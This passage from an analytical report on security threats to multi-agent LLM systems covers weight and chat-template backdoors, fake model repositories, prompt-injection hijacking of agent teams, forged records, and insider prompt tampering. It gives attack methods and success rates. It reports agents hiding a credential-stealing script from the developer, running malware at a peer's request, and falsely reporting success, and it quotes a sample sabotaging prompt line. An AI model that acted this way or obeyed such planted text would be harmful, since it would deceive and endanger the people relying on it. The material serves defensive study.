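An attacker with a finished model can also edit its weights directly, without touching the training data. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) considers attackers who can alter a published model file, such as a dishonest maintainer or someone who has taken over a publisher's account. Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, tried to insert hidden outputs into 18 models ranging from 124 million to 31 billion parameters.

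The most striking result concerns Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion parameters. Changing about 0.0002% of them, or some 5,600 numbers, made the model print a short fixed marker when the trigger was present. The edit took five and a half minutes. To see whether it disturbed normal behaviour, Tanveer compared the original and edited models on eight prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions for the next word:

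D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible word x, and D is zero when the probabilities are identical. D averaged 0.000015, and both models ranked the same word first every time. By comparison, Tanveer fine-tuned two copies of the older model GPT-2 identically except for the random seed, and they differed by 0.0566.

Phi-2 was an exception, however. At the standard setting, the hidden marker appeared exactly as intended in 8 of the 18 models, though some of the other runs were incomplete. Two more models produced it after larger edits. Of the six edited models that Tanveer compared with their originals, only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for normal behaviour. The edit to Phi-4-mini raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from about 33 to nearly 10,900. A company would notice such damage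 as soon as it used the model.

The payloads were also modest, since printing a marker harms nobody. When Tanveer tried to make models output text in the form of a tool request, 3 of the 10 tested produced it exactly, and Phi-2 was not one of them. Even a perfectly formed request does nothing until the wrapper accepts it and runs the tool. Tanveer acknowledges this limit, and also that most of the insertion results come from a single run per model and that eight prompts cannot establish that an edited model behaves normally everywhere.

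Tanveer also built a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger. It feeds the model rare and special tokens, watches for unusual internal activity, and searches the output for requests to run programs or fetch files. It then gives one of three verdicts. The results for 22 model files were as follows.

| True state of the file | Verdict "backdoored" | Verdict "suspicious" | Verdict "clean" |
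|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5 files) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17 files) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Every file the scanner labeled "backdoored" in this test was backdoored, so that label would be useful to somebody investigating a doubtful file. But the scanner cannot tell a company which model is safe to use, because it labeled no file "clean" and labeled one backdoored file "suspicious" along with the 17 sound ones. It detected four of the five backdoored files, but that rate is not a reliable forecast for other files, because Tanveer refined the scanner's rules on these same files and some of the backdoored ones were variants of each other.

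Comparing a suspect file with a trusted original gives stronger evidence that the model was changed, but not that the change was malicious. In one test, the comparison flagged two backdoored models and a harmless fine-tune, and the harmless model scored similarly to one of the backdoored ones. A company that has a trusted original of the model it wants can also run that instead of the suspect file.

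### Hidden instructions in the chat template

Fogel and colleagues studied an attack that alters a model's *chat template* and leaves its weights and training data unchanged. A language model reads one continuous stream of text, and the chat template is a small program that converts a conversation's separate messages into the format the model was trained on. The template runs every time someone calls the model. In a GGUF file it is stored next to the weights, and most users assume that it only handles formatting.

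Fogel and colleagues, at Pillar Security and Fujitsu, added fewer than ten lines to such templates. If the latest user message contains a chosen phrase, the altered template inserts a hidden instruction before the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, it produces the same text as the original template. The attacker then uploads the altered file and waits for people to download it.

In tests on 18 models from seven families, the researchers used a harmless-looking request for precision as the trigger and told the models to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without the trigger or without the altered template, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. For example, one model said Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, when he wanted him to become a priest.

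Their demonstration on OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, closely resembles the example of the invented software company. The trigger was a request to get an application ready for production, which a developer might well make. In five trials with the trigger, the agent did the work and also inserted a script that could send visitors' login data to the attacker. It told the developer about the legitimate changes but not the script. In five trials without the trigger, the researchers found nothing wrong in the generated files. The template checks the latest user message on each call, so a planner's instruction to the coder could set off the coder alone while the reviewer behaved normally.

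Results varied more in larger tests. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of triggered cases with one model, 69% with a second and 19% with a third. Defences against prompt injection had little effect because they guard against hostile text in the material an agent reads, while the template places the hidden instruction among the operator's instructions. On a second benchmark, one defence reduced the success rate for the most vulnerable model from 83% to 36%, but it stopped the agent from completing any ordinary tasks.

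When the researchers uploaded altered files to Hugging Face, the platform's security scans raised no warning. The scans look for malware and unsafe file formats, but a template is plain text containing ordinary programming logic. The researchers later removed the files and told Hugging Face about the gap, but the company had not committed to a fix when they published.

A tampered template should be the easiest kind of model tampering for a careful operator to detect, because a person can read a template but not billions of weights. The company can extract the template from the downloaded file, compare it line by line with the publisher's version, and read any differences. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but they consider the comparison impractical at scale because many organisations change templates for good reasons, and each change would look suspicious. That is a serious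 problem for a platform, but much less so for a company that runs one model and has one template to check at each update. Even a platform may be able to manage the checks, since the 1.8 million GGUF files that the researchers counted contained only 3,130 distinct templates. Security firms have begun to look for tampering. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* investigates GGUF templates on Hugging Face for files that work correctly but steer the model.

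### Malicious repositories found so far

Laboratory demonstrations show that an attack is possible, while real incidents give some idea of what attackers choose to do. So far, attackers have mostly targeted the computer running the model.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, HiddenLayer identified a malicious imitation on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the imitation copied the real model's description almost word for word and included a file that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows machines. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the instructions were to download the repository and run a script. Hugging Face then disabled access to the repository.

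The repository reached the top of the platform's trending list with 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. These numbers are weak evidence of how many people it harmed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer thought the numbers were almost certainly inflated, and heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* adds that the likes came largely from automated accounts. A download led to infection only if the victim also ran one of the files on Windows. The attackers probably inflated the count to win trust, so popularity is a poor guide to safety.

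An older method hides code in a model file saved with pickle, a Python data format that can run commands when someone loads the file. heise online's report *Hugging Face* describes two such models that the platform's security checks did not flag as unsafe. At least one looked like a test of the technique rather than a working attack. The Next Web (2026) writes that the security firms JFrog and ReversingLabs had found models with "hidden backdoors" by 2024. In such reports, "backdoor" usually means a way into the computer, not a trigger in the model's weights.

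Neither the fake Privacy Filter nor the pickle files needed to change how a model behaves. A form of the access claim explains why. An attacker who can persuade a company to run an unknown program can take its passwords at once, and has little reason to build an agent that may or may not sabotage the product months later. This reasoning is weaker for a company that refuses to run bundled scripts and accepts only formats designed not to execute code, because the attacker is then left with altering weights or templates. The known incidents may also overstate how much more common malware is than altered model behaviour, because scanners are much better at finding malware than hidden behaviour.

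### What the base rate measures

The Malspark scan of public model repositories found 5 malicious ones among 3,273,389, with 2,428 downloads. Dividing one number by the other gives a base rate:

5 / 3,273,389 ≈ 1 in 655,000

Among just the 226,310 repositories that hold GGUF files, the rate is about 1 in 45,000. It would be 1 in 36,000 using the smaller count of GGUF repositories that Fogel and colleagues made in April. Critics can fairly cite all of these low rates as evidence that a scanner would be very unlikely to flag a randomly chosen repository as malicious.

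But a company does not choose at random. If wᵢ is the probability that it picks repository i, and mᵢ is 1 when that repository is malicious and 0 when it is not, its risk from one choice is

P = Σ wᵢmᵢ

This equals the base rate only if the company is equally likely to pick any repository on the platform. A company that goes straight to a well-known publisher gives almost no weight to the bad repositories. If an employee searches for a new model by name and takes the first result on the trending list, the weight on an impostor could briefly be large, as it was in May 2026. Attackers copy the models that people are looking for, so mᵢ and wᵢ tend to rise together.

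The number of malicious repositories is also uncertain, because a scan counts only those it recognises. If it recognised one in ten, there would be about 50, and the overall rate would be 1 in 65,000. Scans are especially likely to miss backdoored weights, since current methods are poor at telling them from clean ones. They also miss repositories the platform has already removed, including a fake that attracted many people within a day.

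The measured rate of compromised models depends heavily on what the scanners count. The Next Web reports that Protect AI, a firm that scans models for Hugging Face, had examined more than four million and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. That is roughly 1 model in 77, more than 8,000 times the rate from the Malspark scan. Most of the gap presumably comes from differing definitions, since a scanner can count a pickle file as unsafe even if nobody put hostile code in it. Even real attack code may have been written without harmful intent. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* traces many flagged models to a South Korean research network, which suggests that security researchers made them.

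Download counts don't resolve this either. The 2,428 downloads in the Malspark scan include people who never ran the model and may include automated copies. The fake Privacy Filter alone displayed a hundred times as many downloads, nearly all of them doubtful, so weighting repositories by downloads would let one attacker's fake traffic determine the result.

### The official publisher, hashes and signatures

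Critics reply that a competent operator downloads from the official publisher, fixes the exact version, and checks the files before using them. Most of the known attacks would then fail. The impostor in May used the account name Open-OSS, while the real model was under OpenAI's account, and an altered chat template would not match the publisher's copy.

These precautions are cheap, and the coding team's owner should take them. Each one answers a narrow question.

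| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Official account | the files came from the publisher's page | who controls the account, and how the publisher made the model |
| Pinned version | the files stay the same after the company approves them | whether they were sound when it approved them |
| Hash, a short fingerprint of a file | the download is identical to the file that the fingerprint describes | whether the fingerprint itself came from a trustworthy source |
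| Digital signature | the holder of a particular key approved the file | how the model behaves |
| Template comparison | the chat template is the publisher's own | anything hidden in the weights |

A hash check is only as reliable as the source of the hash. As Tanveer points out, an attacker who replaces a model can publish the matching hash beside it, and the check will succeed. The company needs a hash from a separate source that it has reason to trust, or a signature that it can verify against the publisher's known key.

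The first precaution can also be hard to follow. If the publisher offers only full-precision weights and the company's servers can't hold them, the obvious solution is to download a smaller GGUF copy made by a stranger, but the official publisher's reputation doesn't cover that file. The company can avoid this by downloading the original and converting it itself. This takes some work once per version but removes the unknown third party, so it is one of the more worthwhile precautions.

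Provenance checks are weakest against a fault that entered before the publisher signed the model. The cause may be an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account, an employee who tampers with the weights, or poisoned training data that nobody at the publisher knows about. Boisvert and colleagues corrupted a teacher agent's traces using only a hostile web page, and they cite work by Souly and colleagues that found a small number of poisoned documents enough to affect a language model. An honest publisher could train on such material, sign the model and distribute it from its official page, and the model would pass every check in the table. The platform that hosts the files is another point of failure. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July 2026, though a break-in does not by itself mean that anyone altered a model.

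These possibilities are less alarming than the experiments' success rates might suggest. An attacker who corrupts a major publisher's model reaches thousands of users but knows little about each one, so the trigger and the hidden action have to work in many different systems. The poisoned agents in *Malice in Agentland* could do harm because they had a tool that sent data to an address the attacker chose. A tester that can only run tests and write a report is much less useful to a distant attacker, although a false report may still let a flaw through.

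Because no check before deployment can establish how a model will behave, some researchers propose monitoring it while it runs. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, trained detectors on records of agents' actions, such as the number of files an agent read and the amount of data it sent out. The detectors were 92.7% accurate on the model that produced their training records, but only 49.2% accurate on other models, which is no better than chance. Adding the model's identity as an input and training on records from all six models raised accuracy to 90.6%. Sanna simulated attacks that used poisoned examples and rigged tools, but did not study altered weights. A company using such a monitor would at least have to retrain it whenever the company changed the backbone model.

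## Trusted models hijacked through the text they read

An attacker can take control of an agent without tampering with its model or breaking into its server. Agents read text that their operator did not write, and a language model takes in instructions and information as one stream, with no reliable way to tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits that weakness. In a multi-agent system, an agent that reads a hostile page can also influence agents that never open the page and have more powerful tools.

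### From a web page to the agent that runs code

Suppose the coding team's researcher can browse the web but cannot run programs, while the tester can run programs but cannot browse. The company may have divided the tools this way as a precaution. An attacker can get around it in four steps:

1. The planner asks the researcher to look up a software library, and the researcher opens a page that the attacker wrote. The page shows a false error notice, according to which the documentation will open only if someone runs a certain file.
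2. The researcher cannot run the file, so it reports the obstacle to the planner.
3. The planner looks for a way around the obstacle, as it would with a real error, and asks the tester to run the file.
4. The tester complies because the request came from the planner. The attacker's program now has the same access to the company's systems as the tester.

The researcher treated the page as technical information, the planner treated the researcher's report as an accurate account of the work, and the tester treated the planner's request as what the company wanted. None of them checked where the request came from. Security engineers call a program in the tester's position a *confused deputy*, meaning that it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority gets it to act for them.

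*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes this as hijacking a team's control flow, the order in which its agents act. The paper distinguishes data, the content that agents produce, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports, which the orchestrator uses to decide what happens next. The orchestrator can't ignore metadata, because the team needs it to recover from ordinary faults.

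The attacker needs no access to the company's prompts, weights or message software. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that the compromised agent relays the attack through its normal messages. The access claim therefore does not apply to this kind of attack.

The effect normally ends with the job, when the hostile text drops out of the agent's context, but it can last longer if the agent has a memory. In one demonstration from Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a web-reading agent saves a false user preference it found on a page. When it later visits a different page containing code, the saved preference leads it to send that code to another agent, which runs it.

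### Hijacked teams in 2025

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents: AutoGen (with three orchestrators), CrewAI and MetaGPT. They ran the teams on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, all long superseded. A user made an innocent request, such as asking what a page contained. The attack counted as successful if the team ran a program that would give the attacker remote control of the computer.

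The results for GPT-4o depended on the orchestrator and on how the attack arrived.

| System | Web page leading to a second file | Web page containing the program | File already on the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 27% | 97% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 37% | 95% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 30% | 87% |
| CrewAI | 62% | not tested | 68% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | not tested | 8% |

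The range of 58% to 90% is for web attacks in which the page directs the team to fetch another file. When the page itself contained the program, the rate on AutoGen fell to about a third.

GPT-4o looked much safer against more familiar attacks. When asked outright to run a malicious program, it refused 72% of the time and never ran it. The two Gemini models never refused and ran the program in 41% and 37% of cases. Across the three frameworks, injection templates from earlier research succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases. One agent's refusal didn't necessarily stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coder refused to write the malicious program, so the file-reading agent wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings next to the dangerous code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then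 told it to go ahead.

These baselines show that resistance to known injection templates poorly predicts how a team will behave. We can't tell from them whether the team structure caused the failure, because none tested the same false error message on a single agent with all the tools. Triedman and colleagues treat hijacking as distinct from prompt injection, while Trail of Bits calls it a variant. It is prompt injection in the sense used here, because the attacker's text comes to function as an instruction.

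### Obeying a peer

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested more directly whether models obey another agent when they would refuse a person. They tried to get 18 models to install malware through a direct request from a user, through hidden text in a document that the agent retrieved, and through a second agent. In the last case, one agent read the document and passed the command to another agent that could use the command line.

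Seventeen of the 18 models (94.4%) were vulnerable to the direct request, 15 (83.3%) to the document and all 18 to the peer. These are shares of models, not attack success rates, because each model faced up to 18 attempts by each route and counted as vulnerable after a single success. A better comparison is the success rate of the most effective prompt on each route, which was 77.8% through a document and 100% through a peer.

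The finding that models obey a peer after refusing a user is true but rests on very few cases. Only one model, a version of Llama 4, refused the user every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 gave in to the user but resisted the document. All three ran the malware for a peer.

Trust in a fellow agent may not fully explain why the second agent complied. The text hidden in the document combined the command with urgent language and demands to ignore other considerations. The first agent passed on only the command, so the second agent never saw the suspicious wording. The second agent's only role was also to carry out the first agent's instructions. A company would face the same problem whatever the cause, but if the role is to blame, rewriting it might help.

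Passing a request through a second agent gave some protection when that agent had a narrow tool. The researchers gave three of the models a tool that only checks whether another computer is reachable. The direct and document attacks still succeeded by adding extra commands to the tool's input. In the two-agent version, the second agent extracted the address it needed and dropped the rest. When the tool had an option for running other programs, the attack through the second agent worked again on all three models.

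### Current models and forged records

By 2026, the crude version of the attack worked less well on leading products, but a subtler version still succeeded. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents that can delegate work to cheaper models. Opus 5 led and Haiku 4.5 did the reading in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6-sol led and GPT-5.6-terra did the reading in Codex.

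The agents answered questions about 180 invented facts by searching a folder of files. Wang and Mannby left the genuine record in place and added forged ones that contradicted it. A careful reader could spot each forgery by its date, which was earlier than that of the record it claimed to correct, or by its lack of a reference line that every genuine record had. Some forgeries were notes from a supposed senior archivist, and others combined several kinds of false document. The table shows for how many of the 180 facts the system adopted the false answer.

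| Product and forgery | Lead model reads alone | Cheaper model reads alone | Lead delegates to cheaper model | Lead delegates to equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined forgeries | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

The harm in these tests came from giving the reading to a model that missed the flaws and then acting on its summary, not from delegation itself. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgeries itself, it noted their missing provenance in all 180 cases, while Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180. Opus still adopted the false answer in 21 of those 96 cases, so the lead model also contributed to the failures.

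The sender's role also mattered. Wang and Mannby kept the wording of a forged report the same, and models adopted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, but in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer.

This is partly reassuring for the coding team. All five agents share one model, so the researcher is as careful as the planner, though an open-weight model may be careless in both roles. The attack also failed to carry over to a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with one quick search. But some forgeries fooled even the lead models. Codex adopted a forged correction notice in 172 of 180 cases without any delegation, and both products accepted the notice almost every time once its two flaws were removed.

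The forged records contained no instructions, so this is deception more than strict prompt injection. Wherever Wang and Mannby tried an explicit instruction to automated readers, the agents resisted it. But *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent running on GPT-5.4 still followed some unsafe instructions during long coding tasks. It did so 2.6 times as often when the instruction was in a README or TODO file as when the same instruction was in a code or data file. Developers use README and TODO files to give directions, so an agent that ignored them would be less useful. An attack on the company is therefore more likely to succeed through the documentation bundled with an outside library than through the library's data files. In most of the failed attacks, the agent ignored the instruction rather than recognising and rejecting it, so the company can't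 count on being warned of an attempt.

A single success rate also doesn't show at which stage models differ. Wang and Zhang, of MIT and the University of Chicago, marked injected text with a unique token and followed it through 950 runs on five frontier models. They recorded whether an agent read the text, stored it, relayed it and acted on it. Every model was fully exposed to the text, and the models differed only in the later stages.

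All these experiments were designed to expose an agent to the hostile text. The users in Triedman's experiments asked about the malicious page or file, Lupinacci and colleagues made their document more likely to be retrieved, and Guo and colleagues chose files that the agent had opened in every clean run of a coding task. The success rates therefore apply only to agents that encounter such text. How often the company's research agent opens a malicious page depends on which pages it reads and whether anyone has a reason to target them.

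### A message that spread through Microsoft's agents

Most of these attacks took one or two hops. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5, posted in forums, exchanged private messages and traded goods.

In one test, an attacker sent an agent a single message asking it to hand over private data and forward the request to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each complied. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents hit limits on how many actions they could take. The attack used more than 100 language model calls, which the agents' owners paid for.

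In another test, the attacker asked one agent to act as a helper to a second agent and find out about its setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, and over five messages the second disclosed its owner's medical schedule, disability accommodation and emergency contact. The second agent never saw the attacker's message, and nothing it saw indicated that an attacker was involved.

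Some agents resisted. When three accounts controlled by the attacker vouched for one another to make a false audit look genuine, many agents complied, but one replied that "a chorus is not a credential." Another agent's statement about privacy became popular on the forum, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

The platform favours an attacker more than the coding team does. Each agent represented a different person, and the attacker could message agents directly and register new ones. Outsiders can do neither in a single-operator system. Microsoft Research also gives no success rates for most of the cases it describes. The forwarding test is the most relevant to the company, because it required only that one message get in and that the agents could write to one another. In a team of five with fixed message routes, the same message could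 spread along fewer routes.

### Controls at the boundaries between agents

Paul and Nandy (2026) measured how much an operator can gain by checking messages inside a team of agents as well as at its edge. Their paper, *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, was presented at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. The team's six agents analysed company filings, and the attacker controlled some of the content they processed but none of the agents. Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each, and counted an attempt as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope.

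When the only defense was protective wording in the agents' prompts, 31.2% of attacks succeeded. Attacks through tool results succeeded most often, at 43%, followed by messages between agents at 31%, manipulation of the orchestrator at 28% and hostile user input at 19%. The researchers then added four controls: signed messages with a record of their origin, filters at every agent's boundary, tools limited by role, and a monitor for unusual message patterns. They report that together these reduced the overall success rate to 4.2%.

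The 4.2% figure doesn't follow from the rates for the four categories after all the defences, which average about 3.2% when weighted in the same way as the original 31.2%. The tests used models from 2024 and took the highest rate among three, which probably overstates the initial danger to a current system. They also used a fixed set of attacks. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the defences might do better against their system, and they cite a review in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time.

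The effect of signatures is especially hard to interpret. They reportedly reduced the success of attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%, because injected instructions lack a valid signature. But a researcher agent that has read a hostile page still signs its report with a valid key, so the signature would not stop an attack carried in that report. The record of origin could help if the planner used it to treat anything derived from the web as unverified.

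The software around the models can enforce limits that don't depend on any model noticing the attack. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) hid a forged approval in a document that a four-agent pipeline retrieved. They measured separately whether the attacked agent's judgement failed and whether the unauthorised action took place. Authorisation rules outside the models could contain the attack even after an agent had accepted the forgery. In the coding team, such rules could stop the tester from running the attacker's file even if the planner believed a false report.

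### Is this an input problem or a malicious agent?

On the broader definition used here, the researcher agent is malicious for as long as the hostile text makes its outputs serve the attacker. Critics can reply that no agent here is malicious, because the model is sound, its prompt is intact and the fault lies in a web page, so the operator should clean up the input. The threat model of Triedman and colleagues gives this objection some support, since it assumes benign agents that the attacker does not control. The practical question is whether the company should do anything differently because the cause is a web page.

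The company should treat an agent hijacked through text differently, in several respects, from one whose model files were altered. To recover, it can clear the agent's context and memory, whereas it would have to replace altered weights. Hashes and signatures on model files do nothing against a malicious web page. Filters on incoming text help, though they rarely help against an altered chat template. The other agents also stay sound unless the attack reaches them, so the reviewer remains a useful check even though it runs on the same weights as the researcher.

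Prompt injection also limits what a researcher may assume about the attacker. A stranger's page reaches the agents that read outside material, and it can affect the planner or reviewer only through them. Its author usually doesn't know the team's prompts and can't adjust the attack after each round of discussion. Prompt injection is therefore a good reason to study an agent that gives false reports or makes harmful requests during one job, but a weaker reason to study a saboteur that knows the whole team and adapts to it for weeks, unless the attacker can also write to the agents' memory or keep supplying new text.

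Filtering the input does not stop every attack. In Paul and Nandy's tests, boundary filters alone reduced the success rate of attacks through tool results from 43% to 9.5%. An operator can also overlook a channel. Trail of Bits built a team of agents that checked web pages for hostile content, then defeated it by putting the hostile text in the page's address, which the agents did not check.

The cause of a false report makes little difference to the agents that receive it. Once the researcher has summarised a malicious page in its own words, the planner may receive a fluent false report with none of the attacker's wording left for a filter to find. The planner could receive the same report if somebody had backdoored the researcher's weights or rewritten its prompt, or if the researcher had misread a genuine page. In every case, the planner needs a way to check the claim against the original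 source, and the tester needs limits on what it can run at another agent's request. Trail of Bits therefore advises builders to treat every agent as potentially compromised and to put the checks in the software that routes the work, because a hijacked agent can misreport its own security.

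## Insiders who can change prompts, weights or code

An employee of the company may have written the tester's prompt and read months of its logs, while someone who writes a hostile web page has to guess how the coding team works. Employees fit the assumptions of many experiments better than strangers do, because they can rewrite one agent's profile, leave the other four alone, and adapt the change to the rest of the team. But the access claim also applies best to employees.

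### Who can change what

How much one person can change alone depends on how a company assigns permissions, and job titles are only a rough guide. In the invented company, four groups can alter an agent.

| Role | What the person can alter | Effect if nobody else has to approve it | Ways to do harm without an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt editor, perhaps a product manager | each agent's standing instructions | the new text applies from the next job | few, if the person cannot change the product's code |
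| Fine-tuning engineer | training examples and the resulting weights | altered weights reach all five agents | copying the weights or the training data |
| Deployment staff | model files, chat template, wrapper, message routes, tool permissions | almost any change, to one agent or to all | very many, including shutting down the servers |
| Contractor | whatever a temporary account allows, such as example conversations | bad examples may enter the training data | usually few |

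Prompts are easy to overlook. If the company keeps them on a settings page instead of in its code repository, an employee may be able to rewrite the tester's instructions without the review that a one-line code change needs.

A second person may approve training data without being able to check it properly. In tests by Boisvert and colleagues, 100 poisoned samples were enough to create a working backdoor. If a dataset of about 4,100 samples includes that many, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has roughly a 70% chance of seeing at least one, and still has to recognise it as poisoned.

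### Cases at xAI and ByteDance

The clearest evidence that one employee can change a deployed model's instructions comes from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin also said that the employee thought the change would help, and that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out.

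The second case was more serious. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that xAI reversed the change.

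xAI did not name anyone, give a motive or explain how the change got past review. Its promise to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review implies that an employee was responsible. Grok also generated replies that blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's output isn't evidence of what happened inside the company.

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*, reports that the intern worked on the commercial technology team and, according to ByteDance, had no experience at its AI Lab. Social media posts claimed that the incident involved 8,000 graphics processors and caused up to $10 million in damage, but ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated".

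In the statement quoted in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*, ByteDance says the intern interfered with a research project but did not affect its commercial projects or large models. Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, however, reports that the research project was unaffected too. ByteDance nevertheless sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). According to Mo and Goh (2024), who cite China's state-owned *Legal Weekly*, the company alleges that he manipulated code and made unauthorised modifications.

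These cases provide only limited evidence about malicious agents. The February change at xAI was apparently a well-meant mistake, and the motive for the May change is unknown. The ByteDance intern allegedly meant harm, but disrupting a training run is different from planting a malicious agent, which has to work well enough for the company to keep using it. None of these cases involved a multi-agent system. A handful of news searches covering 2026 found no report of an insider tampering with one, though a company that discovered such tampering might not announce it.

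In an insider case that drew wide attention in October 2026, federal prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in a conference room used for leadership meetings and government briefings. The alleged conduct did not involve tampering with models, and the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegation is true, the device was a more direct way to learn what executives were saying than subverting an agent.

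### Why an insider might bypass the agents

Applied to insiders, the access claim is that they do not need the agent. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make this argument about an earlier kind of machine-learning system. They examined a published attack on a model that looks for hospital staff opening patient records without good reason. They also complain that the field judges attacks less strictly than defences.

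The attacker in that work is a doctor or nurse who wants to read a patient's record without setting off an alarm. The attacker also requests other records, chosen so that the model classifies the whole pattern as normal. This requires detailed knowledge of the model and of who has been opening which records.

Eykholt and colleagues doubt that medical staff would have either. Knowing even 30% of one week's log would mean knowing about 24,700 requests, and they estimate that a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would observe 140 in a week. A member of the hospital's IT staff might have the necessary access, but could also bypass the detection model entirely. An attack that needs technical staff is an ordinary insider threat, and a more robust model would not stop it.

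The same reasoning applies to a deployment engineer at the software company, who could switch off the test or install a flawed version of the product rather than rely on a malicious tester. McAllister and colleagues found that an agent saboteur can fail even when it follows its instructions well, because their Fixer repaired nearly all of the damage.

At least one recent saboteur attacked his employer's systems directly, without using an agent. *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* (Townsend, 2026) reports a 32-month sentence for a former infrastructure engineer who deleted administrator accounts, reset hundreds of passwords and demanded 20 bitcoin to spare the company's servers. The case illustrates how little an administrator needs an agent to do damage, though a single case can't show what insiders would prefer at a company whose agents write much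 of its code.

The argument depends on a comparison of permissions. Let D be the set of actions that a person can take directly, and A the set of actions available to the agents that the person can alter. An insider gains no new powers from the agents if

A ⊆ D

that is, if the person could already do everything the agents can. This is likely to be true of the deployment engineer. If A includes a harmful action that D lacks, altering an agent gives the insider a new power.

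### Editing a prompt without access to the code

A prompt editor at the software company may be unable to change the product directly. The coder agent can change it, though, so the editor gains some of the coder's permissions by rewriting its instructions. The coder then becomes a confused deputy, as the tester does when it runs a stranger's file. The redundancy argument fails here because the editor can't carry out the easier, direct attack.

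The February 2025 case supports part of this reply. It shows that an xAI employee could change a live prompt alone, but published accounts don't establish whether the same employee could also change production code. If they could, the redundancy argument would still apply. Even the claim that xAI let people change prompts without review was disputed at the time. VentureBeat quotes Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asking whether this was possible, and another commenter insisting that it was not.

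xAI's statement in May complicates the picture further. The company described a "code review process for prompt changes", which suggests that it handled prompts much as it handled code. The people who could edit one may therefore have been the people who could edit the other. A company doesn't need a public incident to settle the question for its own system, since it can compare the list of people who can edit prompts with the list of people who can change the product.

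### Harm that is harder to trace

An insider who could attack directly might still prefer to work through an agent if that made the harm harder to trace. Deleted data is obvious, but people can mistake a biased testing agent for an unreliable one. Suppose someone adds this line to the agent's prompt: "Ignore failures in the login tests, which are unreliable." The instruction sounds reasonable and might be right. If the company later ships a security hole in the login code, it may blame the test suite or the model.

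Such damage can be hard to notice, as when a false comment reassured Huang and colleagues' agents about a bug. The company may take months to suspect the tester. Once it does, it may need only minutes to find the prompt change and the account that made it, if it keeps a history of changes.

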